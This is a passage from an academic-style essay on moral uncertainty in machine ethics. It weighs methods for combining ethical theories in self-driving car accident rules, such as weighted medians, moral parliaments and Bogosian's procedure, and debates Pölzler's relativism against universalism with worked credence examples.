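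Suppose the parliament considers the original six-person case alongside an equally common crash involving two people. In the second crash, one path gives them survival chances of 40% and 95%, and the other gives both of them 65%. The first path causes 0.05 fewer expected deaths, while the second raises the lowest survival chance from 40% to 65%. The harm-minimising delegates could accept the second path in exchange for a swerve in the six-person case.

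Compared with a 40:60 lottery for both decisions, the harm-minimisers avoid 0.78 expected deaths in the first crash and accept 0.02 more in the second. For the Rawlsians, the lowest survival chance falls by 0.06 in the first crash and rises by 0.10 in the second. Both groups do better by their own measure, so nobody has to compare the theories on a common scale.

The engineer would have to specify how the delegates bargain, though, and usually more than one deal would suit both groups. Whether the car swerved towards the sixth person would also depend on which other crashes the delegates were negotiating over, and that would be hard to explain to her family. The parliament's slowness is not an objection, because it would finish its work long before any crash.

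### Huge stakes and theories without numbers

A theory that the engineer thinks is almost certainly false can still determine what the car does if the theory's scores are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person is in the room on the right and will die without help. The room on the left contains either four people or nobody, with equal probability.

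The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which the left room scores −1 and the right −2. It has 1% credence in a theory with a very strong duty to save anyone in immediate danger, under which the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism favors the left.

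Infinite stakes create a worse problem. Suppose the engineer has a tiny credence in the view that steering a car into a bystander is infinitely wrong. The car will then never do so, however many lives that would save. But she should presumably also have a tiny credence in the view that letting five people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have some chance of being infinitely wrong, so the method cannot recommend either.

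MacAskill and colleagues answer that infinite values cause the same trouble for decisions made under uncertainty about facts. For example, nobody can rule out that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the analogy between the two, but engineers can't program a car with a solution that hasn't been found yet.

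Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a weighted median. For each option, the robot lists the theories' scores from lowest to highest, adds up its credences in those theories in the same order, and takes the score at which the total reaches half. The left room then scores −1 and the right −2, so the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median is never fanatical. A milder alternative, the trimmed mean, discards the most extreme scores and averages the rest.

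A drawback of the median is that it always follows the more likely theory when there are only two. The engineer's car would therefore stay in its lane rather than make the gentle swerve.

Other theories provide no numbers to multiply. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's is one of them. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out a procedure from Bogosian that lets a machine combine such theories with numerical ones:

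1. Merge the theories whose scores are comparable into one, weighting each by its credence.
2. Give Borda scores to the options on theories that only rank them.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the credences, add, and choose the option with the highest total.

The order of the steps can produce a strange result, as MacAskill and colleagues point out for a similar procedure. Suppose a theory with credence 4/9 only ranks the options, putting A first, B second and C last. Two other theories assign scores that can be compared with each other. The first, with credence 2/9, assigns 20 to A, 10 to B and 0 to C. The second, with credence 3/9, reverses these scores. A is the best option according to theories with two thirds of the total credence.

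Step 1 merges the two scoring theories into one that has credence 5/9 and favours C only slightly, by 12 to 8. Step 3 then scales up this preference until it is as large as the ranking theory's preference for A, and C wins. If the machine ruled out the scoring theory that favours A, A would win instead, so evidence against a theory can help the option that theory favours.

### Machines that use several theories

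Takeshita and colleagues tried this approach with language models. They trained three models, one each on examples labelled for utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, then gave the three theories equal credence and combined the models' outputs. The results agreed to some extent with common-sense morality. They were also at least as appropriate as those of existing methods, in an evaluation done partly by three doctoral students in philosophy. The training data limited what the experiment could show. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described in each sentence, while a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

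The equal credences came from a survey of philosophers, who divided fairly evenly among the three approaches. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) instead derives credences from the public's choices. Its latent class model assumes that society contains a few groups with different moral preferences, and it estimates each group's preferences and size from those choices. The size of each group becomes the machine's credence in that group's morality.

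In an imagined society, AI systems chose transport policies. One system used a single set of moral preferences, and the other divided its credence among the preferences of different groups. The two sometimes chose different policies, which shows that ignoring moral uncertainty can change what a machine does, but not that the second system chose better.

A universalist also has reason to be wary of these credences. If 60% of people favour Leben's rule, that may be some evidence for it, but it does not make the rule 60% likely to be true. Such models can also reintroduce the problem of scale. They usually estimate preferences relative to the randomness in people's choices, so a group that answers consistently gets larger scores and more influence unless researchers correct for this.

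Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman had moral theories vote on a machine's decisions as it learned by trial and error. Each theory had a limited number of votes for a series of decisions and could save them for those that mattered most by its standards. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) note that this system has difficulty comparing theories that score acts with theories that only permit or forbid them.

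*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that does not use credences in moral theories. It searches for a plan that can be defended whatever the outcome. The planner compares each possible outcome of a plan with the outcomes of the alternatives. There is an objection to the plan under a moral theory if the plan led to a violation that an alternative avoided and was more likely than that alternative to lead to one from the start. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Engineers can also rank some theories above others, so that objections under a lower-ranked theory do not count against a plan that a higher-ranked one favours.

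They tested it on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, which would put her at risk. Under one theory, only Hal's welfare mattered, and under another, only Carla's. In some runs they added a ban on stealing.

| Theories and their ranking | Score for Hal | Score for Carla | Weighted objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
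| Carla's welfare first | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |

The planner did not steal Carla's insulin only when her welfare had the highest priority. Adding the ban more than doubled the objections to stealing but did not change the plan. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, though the planner compared at most eight candidate plans.

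Because the planner counts objections, it has a version of the problem with following the likeliest theory. If engineers entered both versions of Leben's rule at the same rank, the planner could count two objections to the same swerve, one from each version.

Credences in moral theories might also need to change with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a machine should rely less on utilitarianism when it has little time or information to predict consequences. They let it use different credences for different actions, since it may predict the results of one action much better than another's.

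If the credence given to each theory varies between options, a machine can reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose braking scores 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while swerving scores 9 and 1. Braking is better on both theories. But if the credences are 0.2 and 0.8 for braking and 0.5 and 0.5 for swerving, the weighted total is 3.6 for braking and 5 for swerving, so the car swerves.

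Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds within each of them, and they do not think it is necessarily a flaw. A universalist would find it hard to accept. Poor information about a swerve is a reason to be less sure how many people it would kill, which the expected deaths should already reflect, but not a reason to think utilitarianism less likely to be true.

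Planners for self-driving cars tend to combine ethical principles without using credences. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes one that minimises risk according to four principles at once, and proposes another that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it calculates risk. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports the criticism that such planners do not make clear how their designers chose the principles or how the software resolves conflicts between them. If a planner adds principles together, the weight on each one serves as both a credence and a scaling factor. A weight of 0.4 on total harm could mean that the designers doubt the principle, or that they are sure of it and the weight reflects the units in which they measured harm. A regulator would need to know which before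 deciding whether the weight was reasonable.

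## Whether the hard part is moral theory or knowing what people believe

Engineers need ways of weighing moral theories only if they don't know which theory is true. Pölzler argues that this is mainly a problem for universalists. They face "extreme moral uncertainty", because utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists have each produced several competing theories, which give different answers about accidents. A universalist carmaker therefore runs a high risk of installing the wrong rule, whichever theory it relies on. A relativist carmaker already knows that it should follow the dominant moral beliefs of the society where the car is driving, and mainly lacks data about what those beliefs are. Pölzler counts this as an important advantage of relativism, since mistakes on the road kill people and people badly want to avoid the guilt and regret of a moral mistake.

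Pölzler concedes that the data may be hard to get. Respondents may have no clear view about crashes in which somebody must die, and may find such crashes unrealistic or even funny. Pölzler also concedes that many universalist theories would leave a carmaker with less empirical uncertainty than relativism does.

There are plausible arguments for universalism, relativism and nihilism, and Pölzler thinks nobody can be confident which is correct. Pölzler therefore claims only that the hard part of writing an accident rule is moral theory if universalism is true, and finding out what people believe if relativism is true.

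Even so, the comparison is uneven, because universalism is a family of theories, while the relativism Pölzler compares it with is a single theory. An engineer who assumes that utilitarianism is true also knows the principle and mainly lacks data, in her case about who would survive. Relativism is a family too, since Harman, Prinz and Wong each tie moral truth to something different. Pölzler's own version leaves four terms undefined, and if each had just two possible meanings, there would be 16 versions of it. An engineer who was sure that one of them was true, but not which, would still need to do some theoretical work.

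Relativists may have less of this work to do, because different versions of relativism will often agree. If 90% of people supported a rule in every region and under every wording, all 16 versions would probably recommend it. But universalist theories also often agree, for example that cars should ignore people's sex.

### The risk of being wrong

Pölzler supports the claim by citing work on machines that give moral advice. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, consider systems that might advise a judge on a sentence or a hospital on who should get a liver. They compare designs based on moral realism with designs based on anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Pölzler's relativism is a form of anti-realism, but some kinds of universalism are too, so their distinction only partly matches Pölzler's distinction between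 relativism and universalism.

A realist adviser would be meant to reveal moral facts that people cannot see unaided. If its advice conflicted with ordinary moral norms, its users could not tell whether it had discovered something or made a mistake. There is no agreed method for discovering moral facts, so Klincewicz and Frank liken the project to building a molecule detector without a testable hypothesis about molecules. The adviser might tell a hospital to give a liver to the wrong patient, in which case the hospital would have done better without the advice.

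An anti-realist adviser would be more like an automated food critic. It could not mislead anyone about objective moral facts, because it would not claim to report any. But its users would have little reason to prefer its opinions to their own, except on factual matters, such as the likely consequences of an action. Its designers would also have to give it starting values, probably those of their own time and place, so it might only persuade people of what they already believed. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism currently carries fewer serious risks, but makes it unclear why anyone should build a moral adviser.

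Both halves of this conclusion are hard to apply to cars. The food critic is fairly harmless because diners can ignore it, but a pedestrian cannot ignore a car. An engineer who sees no point in a moral adviser can decide not to build one, but every self-driving car effectively has an accident rule.

The argument also fails to distinguish the risk of making false claims about objective morality from the risk of treating people wrongly. Anti-realist assumptions protect designers only from the first. Suppose realism is true and it is objectively wrong for cars to put cyclists last. A car that put them last because a majority wanted it to would still be treating them wrongly, even if its designers were anti-realists and never claimed to have found a moral fact.

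The designers' sincerity might not protect them from blame. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports experiments, conducted with James Andow, in which lay people did not regard ignorance of the moral truth as an excuse. If people judge carmakers the same way, a company that confidently relied on relativism will still be blamed by those who think its rule is wrong.

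Relativists have an advantage in checking their work. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, point out that people could check a moral microscope only against their other moral judgements, which raises the question of why they should trust it when it disagrees with them. Frank and Klincewicz compare a machine that simulates human moral judgement to a weather-forecasting model. Forecasters can check their predictions against the weather, and a relativist carmaker could predict how people in Munich would judge a new kind of crash and then ask them. A universalist could not use a survey or experiment to find out whether Leben's rule is true. But the relativist's check works only if the carmaker knows which of people's answers to compare the prediction with.

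### When a larger sample does not help

In one survey, 61% of participants wanted cars to ignore age. In another, which asked about particular impartial rules, 41% of answers favoured ignoring age and the rest favoured saving the child. If researchers repeated both surveys with a million people each and got the same percentages, the margin of error would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point, but the 20-point gap would remain. A relativist would then know almost exactly how people answer each question, but still not know which answers the car should follow.

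A well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Klincewicz and Frank describe, isolates the problem. Participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. They tended to prefer a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, participants tended to prefer the gamble. In that version, either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A relativist who took both sets of answers at face value would have to say that the government should choose the certain option and also that it should choose the gamble.

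Klincewicz and Frank think an anti-realist can accept such inconsistencies more easily than a realist can, because without objective moral facts there is little difference between a moral belief and a moral bias. That may be true of an adviser, which can offer two opinions, but a car has to do one thing or the other.

Better questions will remove some effects of wording. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, people had a weaker preference for utilitarian answers when the text said what "might" happen instead of what "will" happen. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that some participants did not take even "will" to mean certainty, and that participants were less willing to sacrifice someone when they read that an outcome "will" follow than when they read that it was 100% certain. People with the same moral beliefs can give different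 answers because they imagine different facts. Researchers can account for this by asking respondents how likely they thought each outcome was.

The disagreement about age is harder to explain in this way, because both wordings made it clear that the car would kill someone.

People could disagree about which of these answers to use even if they agreed on what "belief" means. We can test this by replacing "belief" with two words, "principle" for people's general answer and "verdict" for their answer about a particular rule. Two engineers can agree that most people in a country hold the principle that cars should ignore age, and that most people also give the verdict that a car should save the child. They can agree about every survey result and still disagree about what the car should do.

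This remaining disagreement looks moral, because the engineers already know all the other facts. One engineer might give more weight to the principle because it treats everyone as an equal, while the other might give more weight to the verdict because people should not have to live with a rule they reject when they see it at work. Both appeal to fairness or respect.

A relativist could try to avoid such appeals by asking which version of relativism best explains how people use words like "wrong". That would give a metaethical reason to choose between the principle and the verdict. It might work, but people use "wrong" to express both. The relativist could also ask the population which of its answers should count. But the result might depend on how researchers worded the question, since people might favour their principles when asked in general and their verdicts when shown an example.

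Many people may also have no settled belief about age and accidents. Lukas Gloor, in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests "under-defined values" as one of several concepts that could partly replace moral uncertainty. If a population's values about age are under-defined, better surveys will show only that there is no belief for the car to follow. On Pölzler's theory, that society would then have no right answer about age.

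### Can anti-realists be morally unsure?

Someone might object that relativists cannot have moral doubts of this kind. If there are no universal moral truths, the only thing to be unsure about seems to be what people think.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are attitudes resembling desires and not beliefs. Michael Smith raised it in 2002 in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*. As Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains, Smith observed that moral judgements vary in three ways:

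- **Certitude** is how confident someone is in the judgement.
- **Importance** is how much the person thinks is at stake.
- **Robustness** is how stable the person's confidence is when new information arrives.

An engineer may be almost certain that braking hard enough to bruise passengers is slightly wrong, but only half convinced that favouring the young is gravely wrong. If her judgements are beliefs, this is easy to describe, because she can believe either claim to any degree. If they are desires, each has only a strength, which cannot represent both how confident she is and how wrong she thinks the act is, because the two vary independently.

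Lenman offers non-cognitivists a solution. On his account, when the engineer wonders whether it is wrong to favour the young, she is wondering whether an improved version of herself, perhaps fully informed and very clever, would disapprove. Certitude is her confidence that this improved self would disapprove, and importance is how strongly it would disapprove.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book on moral uncertainty, reply that Lenman's account captures only empirical doubt, because what a person of a certain description would want is a matter of psychology. The engineer might be sure that a cleverer and better-informed version of herself would disapprove of favouring the young, yet still wonder whether that makes it wrong. Lenman's account cannot accommodate this second doubt.

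Other repairs also face objections. Michael Ridge's account adds the strength of the engineer's desire to follow an ideal adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues object that she would then become less certain of her moral views whenever she fell in love, because her other desires had grown. Sepielli proposed that being certain an act is a minor wrong means being strongly in favour of blaming people mildly for it. Bykvist and Olson reply in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (2012) that depression could weaken this attitude without making anyone less sure what is wrong.

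Makins argues in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021) that what we call moral doubt is ambivalence, a conflict between attitudes, and that it calls for a different response from uncertainty about a fact. If so, an engineer torn about the boy and the adult should not treat her ambivalence as a set of probabilities to multiply. The problem remains open, and Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson call it a difficult challenge for views of this kind in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020).

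Pölzler's relativist does not face Smith's problem, because on Pölzler's theory moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. But the reply to Lenman also applies to her. MacAskill and colleagues point out that, for any non-moral property, someone can be certain that an act has the property but less than certain that the property makes it right. Approval by most people in Munich is such a property, so an engineer can be certain that most people there approve of an act and still doubt that it is right. To have no such doubt, she must also be certain that her exact version of relativism is true.

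Ordinary people's moral uncertainty does not fit Pölzler's account very well either. Theisen notes that moral uncertainty is about objective moral facts for a realist, the values one's culture accepts for a cultural relativist, and one's own values for an individual relativist. In Theisen's second study of how lay people understand this uncertainty, participants interpreted it in one of the two relativist ways in more than two thirds of cases. But when Theisen asked what the aim of resolving it would be, the most frequent answer was to learn about oneself and one's own views. Most participants would have tried to resolve it through introspection or by asking an expert, and few seem to have thought they needed to find out what their compatriots believe.

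### Doubt about relativism itself

A reader commenting on *Why I don't account for moral uncertainty*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that even if subjectivists need not worry about which moral view is correct, they could be wrong about subjectivism, which seems to bring the worry back. The same objection applies to relativism about societies. Pölzler agrees that doubt about metaethics adds to our doubt about what cars should do, because the best accident rule might be one that utilitarians, Kantians or contractualists recommend.

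A small calculation can show how the two kinds of doubt combine. Let r be an engineer's credence in relativism, p the probability that most people in the society approve of a certain rule, and u the probability that the rule is right if universalism is true. Leaving nihilism aside, the probability that the rule is right is

P(right) = rp + (1 − r)u.

In an example with invented credences, two engineers assess the same rule. Anna thinks relativism and universalism are equally likely, and a good survey has made her 90% sure that the majority approves of the rule. Ben is 90% confident in relativism but has poor data, so he is only 60% sure that the majority approves. Both think the rule has a 40% chance of being right if universalism is true.

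| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in relativism (r) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability that the majority approves (p) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability that the rule is right if universalism is true (u) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Probability that the rule is right** | **0.65** | **0.58** |
| The same, after learning that the majority approves | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| The same, after learning that the true universal theory supports the rule | 0.95 | 0.64 |

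Anna would gain little confidence from confirming what the majority thinks and a great deal from learning that the true universal theory supports her rule. The reverse is true for Ben. Learning that the majority approves adds r(1 − p) to the probability, while learning that the universal theory supports the rule adds (1 − r)(1 − u). With Anna's values of p and u, the second adds more unless r is above about 0.86. So someone who leans strongly towards relativism can still gain more confidence from learning that the universal theory supports a rule than from learning that the majority approves of it.

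But the news might be bad, and news is most useful when it changes the decision. Suppose there is one rival rule, and that on either metaethical view exactly one of the two rules is right. If Anna learned that the majority rejected her rule, she would switch to the rival, which would then have an 80% chance of being right. She is unlikely to learn this, because she is already 90% sure that the majority approves of her rule. She is more likely to learn that her rule is wrong under the true universal theory, but the rival would then have only a 55% chance of being right. The next table averages over good and bad news.

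| Average probability of choosing the right rule | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With no new information | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| After learning what the majority thinks | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| After learning what the true universal theory implies | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| After learning whether relativism is true | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The survey and the moral theory are equally useful to Anna, but an answer to the metaethical question would help her more than either. The moral theory would not help Ben, because he would keep his rule whatever it implied. The hardest part therefore depends on the person's credences as well as on the subject.

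The answer also depends on what anyone can find out. A company can commission a survey and have results within months, while philosophers have searched for the true moral theory for centuries and still disagree. So Anna could reasonably spend her budget on the survey. But even if a perfect survey confirmed her rule, there would still be a 30% chance that she was wrong.

The calculation is only an illustration. It treats every wrong choice as equally bad, unlike expected choiceworthiness. It also assumes that public opinion is no evidence about universal morality, but Savulescu and colleagues treat widely shared intuitions as some evidence of what is right. If they are correct, learning that the majority approves should also raise u. Giving some credence to nihilism would lower every probability without favouring either rule.

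Gloor argues that nobody can be confident in an ambitious form of moral realism without already having a clear idea of what morality requires. If that is right, universalists who are also realists cannot remain sure of their metaethics while being as unsure about moral theory as Pölzler says. Realists may reply that some moral truths are obvious, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor answers that this shows only that parts of morality are clear, not that the hard questions have answers. In the case of accident rules, someone can be certain that cars must not favour white people anywhere and still doubt that the case of the boy and the adult has one answer for all societies.

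Gloor's main claim, that universalists must know the moral answers before they can believe that answers exist, is less convincing. A person who sees something large and grey behind the bushes can be sure it is an animal without knowing whether it is an elephant or a rhino. Gloor considers this comparison and objects that moral philosophy, unlike chemistry or mathematics, has no agreed methods for working out what is there. That is a reason for universalists to be less confident, but it does not show that they must know the answers first.

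Pölzler concludes from this doubt that carmakers should give more weight to feasibility and to non-moral consequences, such as the faster adoption of safer cars, because these are more certain. But faster adoption matters mainly because it would prevent deaths, which almost every moral theory values, so it is better described as a moral reason on which the theories agree. Nor is it certain that popular rules would speed up adoption.

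### The facts universalists need

Universalists need empirical research too. Pölzler acknowledges that an act utilitarian car, programmed to take the action with the best consequences in each situation, requires information about the results of every possible action, and that nobody can fully provide it.

How much a factual mistake matters depends on the moral theory. In the six-person case, the sixth person is estimated to have a 50% chance of surviving if the car swerves. No error in that estimate would change what a car that minimises expected deaths should do. Even if she had no chance, swerving would cause 1.25 expected deaths, compared with 2.05 for staying. Under Leben's rule, the car stays because her 50% chance is below the 60% that the worst-off people have if it stays. If her real chance were 61%, the car should swerve, so an error of 11 percentage points would reverse the decision.

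Other universalist rules require different facts. Kauppinen's rule depends on who knowingly created the danger, while a rule to brake and stay in lane requires very little information.

A relativist car needs a survey of local moral beliefs as well as the facts required to apply the local rule. If most people in a country want cars to minimise deaths, a relativist car there needs the same survival estimates as a utilitarian car. The relativist therefore has more to find out than a universalist who installs the same rule, which supports Pölzler's concession about empirical uncertainty. But the relativist may have less to find out when the rules differ. If people in a society simply want cars to brake in their lane, a relativist car needs the survey but hardly any crash predictions, while a utilitarian car still needs those predictions in every crash.

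Researchers can also study people's beliefs for years before a car is sold and correct their own mistakes, but the car has to estimate survival chances in a fraction of a second from whatever its sensors have picked up.

People may not be able to tell whether their doubt is moral or factual. Theisen and Markus Germar gave 402 participants moral scenarios that varied in how certain the facts were and how strongly values conflicted. Uncertain facts mainly increased factual doubt, and conflicting values mainly increased moral doubt, but each also increased the other kind. Someone who feels morally torn about the boy and the adult may therefore be reacting partly to missing information.

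Factual information can sometimes make the choice of moral theory irrelevant. Suppose a car could reliably estimate that the boy had a 5% chance of surviving if it stayed on course, and that the adult had a 95% chance if it swerved. The car should then swerve under both Leben's rule and a rule that minimises expected deaths, so an engineer unsure which rule to use would not have to choose.
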